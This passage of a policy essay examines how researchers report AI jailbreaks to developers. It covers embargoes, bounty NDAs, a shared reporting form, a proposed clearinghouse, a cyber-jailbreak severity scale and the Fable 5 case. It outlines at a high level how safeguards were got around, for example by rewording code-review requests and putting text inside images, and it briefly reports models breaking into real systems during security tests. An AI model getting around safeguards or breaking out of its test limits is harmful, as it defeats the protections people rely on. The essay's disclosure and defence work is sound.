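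Google's first reason seems weak for the most serious harms, because a jailbreak that helps someone make a chemical weapon could harm people outside the chat session. Duplicates are a real difficulty for programmes that pay, but Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme avoids it. The last reason is the strongest, and Google's two critics provide some evidence for it. They report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If jailbreaks are that common, a paid programme could receive hundreds of variations on a few weaknesses.

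This is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a poor reason to give reporters no way to describe an attack and no reply. A company could accept only universal jailbreaks, or only those in a few dangerous subjects, and require reports to include a success rate measured against a control. These conditions would also discourage careless submissions like those that led Google to close its open-source programme to product reports.

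### Two accounts of reporting a jailbreak

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes reporting one text-only jailbreak to three developers. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. He then emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers. One answered, took a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams.

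He sent OpenAI a report through its content form on 20 May. Support staff replied within days, accepted a full transcript and forwarded it to the people responsible. Also on 20 May, he reported the flaw to Google twice through the Gemini app, with details and screenshots, and heard nothing.

By 5 June the Gemini model Rivasseau had tested was giving shorter and less harmful answers to the attack. Anthropic's next model, released on 9 June, included the change he had recommended as the easiest fix. He would like to think his report played a part, but he has no confirmation, and models change for many other reasons. A company that doesn't reply may still have acted on the report, but its silence leaves the reporter unable to tell whether the flaw is fixed, which they need to know before deciding what is safe to publish.

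In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, which the company gives for such reports. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Two people's experiences can't show how often developers ignore reports, and people who got a prompt answer have less reason to write about it. The accounts do agree that personal contacts help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also had to contact people on the right teams personally to get attention, even though FAR.AI works with many of these developers. Most independent researchers have no such contacts.

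Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. That explanation is plausible, but I found no evidence that it applies to xAI, and understaffing or a badly managed inbox would look the same from outside. Ignoring a report also seems legally risky if the sender has kept a dated copy.

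### Sending one report to many recipients

A jailbreak that works on several models requires several reports, since recipients don't pass reports on by default. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

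FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace the many forms for reporting AI flaws with one. It builds on the call for a standard flaw report that Longpre and Appel summarised in 2025. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Recipients wanted a lot of detail and reporters wanted a short form, so only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

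The tester of Tarnfield Vision 3 would first answer three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone use it maliciously, and does it involve sexual images of children? A "yes" to the last question stops the ordinary process. Otherwise, her answers determine the next questions. Once she has named the model and described the flaw, FLARE-AI produces a structured file that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients, which might be Tarnfield, CERT/CC and a public incident database.

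She can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of dozens and have FLARE-AI send it to them. She would probably remove the public database from the recipients until Tarnfield had fixed the flaw, and add the company behind the shopping assistant. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unpatched flaws.

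The main weakness is at the receiving end. FLARE-AI sends reports through automated connections and official email addresses, so a report could go to the same inbox Barton-Cooper wrote to. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems, but participation is voluntary, and a developer that excludes jailbreaks can still reject a correctly formatted report. FLARE-AI also cannot determine which models an attack affects, so someone still has to test them.

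It also can't be used to meet legal reporting duties, because it doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. For now, its most dependable use is to produce one complete report that the tester can send anywhere. A proposed clearinghouse would grade reports and coordinate the fixes.

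### When nobody replies

The reporter should first check whether the company promised a response time. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI vulnerabilities commit to one, compared with 31% of the others. If the company made no such promise, two weeks is a reasonable wait for an acknowledgement, or a few days if the flaw could help someone kill people. If no reply comes in that time, the reporter should send a short reminder with the original date, the summary line and a request for the name of whoever is handling the report.

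The reminder shouldn't mention money or threaten to publish. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits demanding payment as a condition of disclosure, and a reporter who breaches it could lose safe harbour protection.

The next step is to try another contact at the same company. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and Rivasseau's experience suggests that a report sent through a content form or to an individual researcher may get a reply when one sent to the official address doesn't. A message to an individual should say only that a serious report is waiting and when the reporter sent it. The reporter can send the full details once that person confirms where they should go.

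If the company does not respond, an outside organisation may be able to reach it. The table, which draws on the survey by Longpre and colleagues, lists five organisations that accept reports about any company's systems.

| Recipient | What it accepts | Fields on the form (required) | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
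| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 (15) | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 10 (9) | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 19 (7) | Yes | No |

CERT/CC has the most experience of getting companies to respond, and is the natural choice for a prompt injection that exposes data. A jailbreak that only produces prohibited text fits its definition of a vulnerability less well, so the reporter should ask whether CERT/CC will take the report before sending details. 0DIN is a better match because it explicitly accepts jailbreaks. While Fable 5 was suspended over one reported jailbreak, 0DIN announced that it already had eleven, so a reporter should find out what 0DIN will do with a submission, and who else will see it,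 before handing over a working attack. The AI Incident Database publishes what it accepts, so it is unsuitable for an unfixed flaw unless the report leaves out everything an attacker could use.

While waiting for one developer to reply, the reporter should tell any others whose models the attack affects. A company that responds may be able to protect its users within days. Before joining a private bounty program to get an answer, the reporter should read its confidentiality terms, which may forbid warning anyone else.

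The reporter should keep a log of when and to which address they sent each message, and what response they received. Any organisation that takes up the case will need this log. If the finding later becomes public, the log will also help show that the developer had a fair chance to act.

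## Agreeing on embargoes and confidentiality

After a developer acknowledges a report, it has to agree with the finder on how long to keep the flaw secret and whom each may tell in the meantime. An embargo ends on a fixed date, but the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for some AI bounties have no published end date, so the secrecy may last until the developer chooses to lift it.

### How an embargo works

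Suppose the tester who found that the invented Tarnfield Vision 3 helps with fraud proposes a 45-day embargo. It would run roughly like this:

1. On 20 October she sends Tarnfield the report and proposes to publish on 4 December. The clock starts with this notice, so Tarnfield gains nothing by replying slowly.
2. Tarnfield acknowledges the report, and the two settle whom each may tell. If Tarnfield hasn't replied by 4 November, she asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in.
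3. Tarnfield prepares a fix, and she checks whether it works.
4. If the fix is nearly ready as the deadline approaches, Tarnfield can ask for an extension, perhaps to 18 December.
5. If criminals start using the jailbreak, the two shorten the embargo to about a week, because by then the secrecy mostly keeps potential victims uninformed.
6. On the agreed date she publishes, even if Tarnfield hasn't finished. How much detail to include is a separate decision.

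The fixed date gives Tarnfield a reason to hurry, since without one it could put off the work at no cost to itself.

If she worries that Tarnfield will later dispute what she reported, she can publish a hash of the report, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but anyone who later sees the report can check that the two match. Anthropic (2026) does this for software bugs that its models find.

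### How long the secrecy lasts

In software security, 90 days was a common embargo period until AI began to find bugs in large numbers. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for all others, starting with bugs Anthropic reports from January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old period was based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Models can now help with fixes, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate.

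On a security mailing list, open-source developer Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any bug found with AI as trivially discoverable and stop using embargoes. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that how discoverable a bug is depends on whether someone found it with a small model on a desktop computer or spent tens of thousands of dollars to find it. He also argued that AI speeds up reporting more than fixing, and that abandoning embargoes would only interrupt the people fixing the bugs. The mailing lists in question already limit embargoes to 14 days.

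Anthropic's own figures give Dahlman some support. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. Some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms, so the unpatched share isn't a failure rate, but Anthropic is clearly reporting findings faster than maintainers are patching them.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) sets a limit of 60 days for universal jailbreaks and other severe safeguard failures. Transluce is a non-profit evaluator. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, also allows 60 days, but counts from the day HiddenLayer learns of a flaw rather than the day it tells the vendor. HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own products for at least 90 days' notice. Both 60-day limits are at the short end of the 60 to 90 days that guidance for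 language research recommends.

The table compares these periods with CERT/CC's 2000 policy, the detailed terms in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| Finder or coordinator | Kind of flaw | Standard period | Extension | If attackers are using the flaw | If the developer doesn't reply |
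|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Software | 45 days | Possible if a technical standard must change | Shorter | Publishes after 45 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | Software | 30 or 45 days | 14 days | 7 days, plus 7 if a fix is under way | Aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes on time |
| HiddenLayer | AI products | 60 days | 30 days | May be shorter | Publishes after 45 days |
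| Transluce | Severe flaws in AI systems | 60 days | By agreement, if the developer is making an effort | No special rule | No special rule |
| OpenAI | Software | None | Not needed | May publish without consent | May publish without consent |

Embargo periods for software don't translate directly to jailbreaks. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. This extra wait is usually unnecessary for a hosted model, because a new filter protects all users as soon as the developer switches it on. But retraining the model may take longer than any period in the table.

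At least one case suggests that a software disclosure deadline can work for a jailbreak. According to CERT/CC's note on a ChatGPT jailbreak, written by Cullen, OpenAI received notice on 16 December 2024. The entry for OpenAI has an update dated 30 January 2025, 45 days later, and the note reports that the company mitigated the problem. For a hosted model, 45 to 60 days seems a sensible default, with less time if the attack is easy to rediscover.

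Some flaws may not need an embargo. Transluce decides case by case whether to embargo what it calls behavioural flaws, which include hate speech and manipulation. There may be no specific fix to wait for, and publicity may help people choose a safer product. These are good reasons to warn the public promptly that a model responds to hateful requests in pictures, but weaker reasons to release the pictures themselves.

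### Agreements with no end date

OpenAI's biological and chemical bounties, by contrast, require participants to sign an NDA. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten biological and chemical questions, on the condition that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) repeated that sentence, which gives no end date, for a challenge with five biological questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA requirement.

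Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions, or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish everything they submit, indefinitely. The restriction on disclosing resolved vulnerabilities is hard to justify by the need for time to fix them.

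Finders who refuse these terms have fewer options, but Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the case when they write that these finders have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly.

Anthropic's 2026 programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much closer to an ordinary embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that finders may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers about the same jailbreak. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but there is also a technical reason to treat the two subjects differently. Help with finding a software bug loses much of its value to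 attackers once defenders fix it, whereas a recipe for a pathogen keeps working.

An agreement can allow publication after coordination without setting a deadline. In its ordinary security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody until it confirms in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for that confirmation. Researchers joining any programme with similar terms should ask for a date in the agreement.

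OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software than it gives participants in its biological bounty. It usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it may publish without it if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public. It may also inform government agencies and response teams. It generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties.

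OpenAI has no strict timelines for disclosing these software flaws. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. Anthropic looked at much the same trend and shortened its deadlines. OpenAI gives more weight to the maintainer's need for time, while Anthropic gives more weight to the risk that an attacker may find the bug independently.

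OpenAI could defend its stricter bounty terms by pointing out that a jailbreak for biological weapons is more dangerous than most software bugs. That danger justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't justify barring finders from alerting a government agency or saying publicly that a company has left a serious flaw unfixed for six months, because they can do both without revealing the method.

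### One image attack, four developers

The case for confidentiality is strongest when a jailbreak produces weapons content. Until the developer fixes the flaw, secrecy may be the only thing keeping the method from people who would use it. Even after the fix, a variant may still work, and the original may work on another company's model. Anthropic accounts for confidentiality in its draft severity scale, which gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

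One argument against confidentiality is that it withholds information from people who could act on it. A government can't judge how well a safeguard works if it hears only about the attacks that failed, users can't avoid a weak product, and other developers leave the same vulnerability unfixed. Strict terms can also drive away the researchers they are meant to control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing, and quote one potential participant in OpenAI's biological bounty who thought an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask".

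Suppose an altered picture gets hosted models from four developers to give detailed help with a biological weapon, and the finder submits it to the first developer's bounty under an open-ended NDA. That developer blocks the attack within two weeks, but the finder can't safely warn the other three because the terms don't clearly permit it. Anyone who independently discovers the picture can still use it on the other three models, so the fix does little to reduce the danger. This differs from ordinary software, where a patch protects the issuing company's customers, because the potential victims of a weapon aren't the model's customers and remain at risk as long as the attack works on any model.

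Under an embargo, the finder would notify all four developers on the same day. More people would then know about the attack, and Dahlman advises assuming that anyone who receives such material might leak it. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, telling four instead of one would raise the total risk from 2% to about 8%. That increase matters, but it is probably worth accepting so that the other three developers can fix their models. The finder can reduce the risk by notifying only developers whose models the attack has beaten, and by leaving the harmful answers out of the notice.

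Notifying developers on the same day isn't enough unless they also share a publication date. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told several developers in late July 2026 that their models had broken into real systems during its security tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced this separately, with Google last in September. For months, press reports had treated one supplier's problem as a series of separate breakouts. This was a failure of a test environment rather than a jailbreak, so the main harm from the staggered announcements was confusion. With the picture attack, the first announcement would have given attackers a hint about the models that were still vulnerable.

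A coordinator can set one disclosure date for everyone. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) covered several companies' services in a single public note. A similar note on the picture attack could list the affected models, the dates of notice and the developers that had fixed the flaw. That would answer most of the objections to secrecy, and keeping the picture and the harmful answers confidential indefinitely would avoid giving anyone a working attack.

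Anthropic has relaxed the confidentiality terms for partners in Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. The partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared that attackers would target them. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that they may now share findings with other companies, regulators, the press and the public, subject to responsible disclosure norms. Quartz (2026) reports that the change came amid pressure from lawmakers, including a letter from Representative Josh Gottheimer arguing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. His argument applies equally to jailbreaks that work on several models.

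### When nobody can patch the copies

An embargo is useful only if someone can use the time to protect people. The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who keeps a copy to misuse it has no reason to update. A 60-day embargo therefore protects few people and leaves businesses that have built the model into a product unaware of the risk during that time.

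Without a patch, a working attack may stay dangerous for as long as people use the model. For this reason, Transluce makes an exception to its disclosure rules and may withhold dangerous details permanently, especially for open-weight models. So the finder should warn the public sooner than for a hosted model, but may have to keep the method secret for much longer.

Best-effort notice means telling the people who can still do something, without waiting for a complete fix. They include the developer, the platforms that distribute the model, and the larger companies that run it for customers and can put a filter in front of it. The finder can't identify everyone who has downloaded a copy, so a public warning is the only way to reach the rest. Two weeks' private notice seems enough for the known hosts to prepare. The warning should then name the affected versions and describe any filters or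 settings that help. HiddenLayer's policy similarly requires software maintainers to publish an advisory listing possible mitigations when a timely fix is unlikely.

If one of the four developers in the earlier example had released its model's weights, an early public warning about that model might reveal the attack to people who could use it on the three hosted ones. It would be better for the finder to hold the warning until the common date and meanwhile contact the open-weight model's main hosts privately. After that date the three hosted models may be safe, but publishing the picture would still give a working attack to anyone with an old copy of the fourth.

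### Narrower agreements and a clearinghouse

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed NDAs that cover only harmful outputs and full prompts. For a multimodal attack, the full prompt should include the image or audio as well as the text. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The agreements would also let them notify governments and submit the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

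Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Grades can affect the length of an embargo as well as the reward. Anthropic's policy for software bugs sets an embargo of 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 days for a lesser one, and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's view of severity. A maintainer can therefore gain 15 days by grading a bug lower. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders appeal a grade to an independent expert. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would count in published statistics.

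In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would:

- take reports all year from people whose identity it had checked
- grade them by one standard, with outside specialists checking dangerous outputs
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo
- pay and credit the finder afterwards, and publish how often each model was jailbroken and how long fixes took.

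This adds rewards and public statistics to the routing centre that Longpre and Appel called for in 2025. The finder of the four-model attack would need to send only one report, and no single developer could suppress it.

Parts of such a system exist. At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a plan to connect FLARE-AI to CERT/CC's coordination process, so that CERT/CC can issue public identifiers and notes for AI flaws. Neither FLARE-AI nor the CERT/CC process would grade jailbreaks or pay the people who find them.

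Funding is a difficulty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect participating developers to pay for the bounties, which would make the clearinghouse depend on the companies it grades. The sums could also be large, since a hundred universal jailbreaks at OpenAI's current rate of $50,000 would cost $5 million. With a fixed annual fee, developers would at least not save money each time the clearinghouse rejected a report, but public funding would make the clearinghouse more independent.

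Liability may be harder to solve, because every notice from a clearinghouse would add to the written record that developers may already fear facing in court. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. Notifying governments and developers together, as the proposal requires, could have that effect. But the Forum is mainly concerned with what companies volunteer about themselves. The clearinghouse would get its reports from outsiders, so a company couldn't prevent them by staying silent.

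A collection of working attacks on the leading models would also be an obvious target for thieves. The clearinghouse could limit the damage by encrypting each attack for the affected developers, deleting its own copy once they had confirmed a fix, and keeping only a hash and a record of who knew what. But old attacks are useful for training classifiers and for checking that a new model hasn't reintroduced an old weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to host shared datasets for this kind of training, which would mean accepting some of the risk of theft.

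Developers might refuse to join the clearinghouse. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks even from their own disclosure programmes. Their refusal would hurt the funding and the common grading standard, but the clearinghouse could still notify them and set a publication date. CERT/CC has long published on schedule without needing the vendor's agreement. A clearinghouse that can do the same could start with two or three willing developers and warn the others too.

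### What developers already share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum already gives competitors a private channel for sharing information. In March 2025, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the Forum's members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws (including jailbreaks), threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

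Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the channel to share security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many jailbreaks were shared or how long repairs took after sharing, and it gave no example of a flaw that a second company fixed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the channel.

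The agreement weakens the objection that bounty NDAs stop finders from warning other developers. A finder who has signed Anthropic's terms may be unable to warn Google, but Anthropic can share the finding through the Forum. Anthropic decides whether to do so, and the finder may never learn what it decided.

The channel also has large gaps. The Forum limits it to major risks to national security and public safety, so an image attack that produces fake nudes or hateful memes would probably fall outside it. SpaceXAI and Alibaba aren't members, and Alibaba's Qwen models are among the open-weight models that researchers attack most often. The Forum planned to try sharing with other developers, but in May 2026 it still described this as future work. A finder whose attack works on several models should therefore ask the first developer, in writing, whether it will notify the others and by what date,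 and should keep the right to notify them directly if it doesn't.

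## Grading severity and changing the deployed model

After confirming a jailbreak, a developer has to decide how serious it is and what to change. Nearly every change makes the product worse for somebody, so a minor jailbreak doesn't justify much disruption. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

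### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or saves experts a lot of time |
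| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | A single vulnerability | Many types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

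Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in using AI models. A jailbreak that takes a skilled prompter a week to set up may still give professional hackers new capabilities, while one that works for anybody may help only novice hackers. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists twenty vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three.

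The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, the top level, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

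Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a logging tool that a great deal of Java software uses. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked on nothing else, its breadth would have been zero, but reviewers could still have raised the level because the vulnerability was new, hard to find and present in so much software. Today, a jailbreak that gets the same output from a current model is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

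A CJS grade can therefore go out of date. A jailbreak that was serious in January may warrant only CJS-0 by June if a free model has acquired the same ability. The rule against lowering a level applies within one assessment, so a later assessment can assign a lower level. Anyone who records a grade should also record its date and the tools the grader used for comparison.

The draft's discoverability axis gives conflicting scores to a technique that is easy to find but that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but it gets zero because the reporter keeps it confidential. The full score seems right, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the technique.

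Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For years US government agencies set their repair deadlines by that score, although it doesn't show whether attackers are using a vulnerability or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision process that considers such facts. CJS similarly doesn't measure what the jailbroken model is connected to, although the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

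### Scoring an invented image jailbreak

The hypothetical Tarnfield Vision 3 jailbreak, which used pictures of text to get help with fraud, would probably receive no CJS grade because Anthropic treats fraud without malicious software as outside the scope of its cyber safeguards. Suppose the same class of attack also makes the model write code to exploit known software vulnerabilities. It works on about a quarter of attempts, for four types of vulnerability, and the tester has told only Tarnfield.

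**Capability gain** is fairly high if security professionals find that the code saves them a day's work and no freely available model writes anything comparable. If a freely available model does, the score is zero and the grading stops, so Tarnfield needs to compare the code with those models' output first.

**Breadth** is moderate because the jailbreak covers four types of vulnerability but doesn't help with other parts of an attack, such as spreading malicious software.

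**Ease of weaponization** is also fairly high. The attack needs only an ordinary account, and at a 26% success rate, four independent attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success.

**Discoverability** is open to dispute. The tester has kept this version confidential, but researchers have published a good deal about text inside images, and someone who knows that work might find the same version quickly.

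These scores would put the jailbreak somewhere in the middle of the scale. Tarnfield could raise the level if it found that only retraining would stop the attack, since that would leave no quick fix.

An imperceptibly altered image is harder to score because making one may take expertise and a lot of computing, but anybody can upload a copy of the finished file. A grader will therefore rate it difficult to weaponize when scoring the method but easy when scoring the file. Scoring the file seems better, because that is what criminals would pass around. If the file leaks, its discoverability rises from the bottom of the range to the top, and the developer should grade it again that day.

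### Analysis: harms that don't depend on expertise

Anthropic designed CJS for cyberattacks and doesn't claim that it fits other harms. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to cooperate on grading in other catastrophic risk areas, and a company with one working scale may be tempted to use it for everything. The argument that CJS would fit some image harms badly is based on analysis rather than testing.

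A jailbreak might make an image generator produce a sexual picture of a real woman from an ordinary photograph. Other tools can already do this without expertise, so the capability gain is zero and the grade is CJS-0. If the jailbreak works only on photographs of her, its breadth is also zero. Yet one picture is enough to humiliate her, and the availability of other tools does not reduce that harm.

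The comparison with existing tools makes more sense in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch a vulnerability once it is common knowledge, than it does for the woman in the photograph, who has no similar protection. Patching is partly why a model that finds Log4Shell today does little harm.

Other tools still matter somewhat, because fixing the jailbreak would prevent very few pictures if everyone who used it would otherwise have used a different app. That seems unlikely for a popular image generator, which reaches many people who would never search for an app that undresses strangers. A better axis would estimate how many more pictures the jailbreak would cause. The grader should also consider whether the person is recognisable, how explicit and convincing the picture is, and whether copies are already circulating. The axes for ease of weaponization and discoverability could stay much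 as they are. A jailbreak that produces sexual images of children should go straight to the highest level.

Mozilla's AI bug bounty, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on how many developers and models the attack affects, 30% on its flexibility across subjects and 30% on the danger of the output. The scale doesn't measure what attackers gain, so the jailbreak would earn some points for a harmful picture even if other tools could make it. But an attack that affected one of five developers and one of ten models would earn only 0.65 of the 4 points for reach, however badly it hurt someone. The score is reasonable for deciding which attacks the whole industry should hear about, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the one affected developer should act.

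### The Fable 5 case

The best-documented example of a developer changing a model after a jailbreak report concerned cybersecurity and involved only text. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

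Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave three Claude models code with known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped with a differently worded request of a kind defenders make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

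Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

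On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the company arrived hoping to show it had already solved the problem. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged its changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. On 26 June the government let a set of named organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

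The main fix was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model's answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no figure for the increase.

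An example shows why that figure matters. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests are attacks, and that a classifier catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests. It will stop 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests. If the developer makes it stricter and the false alarm rate rises to 2%, the classifier will block about 10,000 more harmless requests and catch at most one more attack.

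### How serious was the jailbreak?

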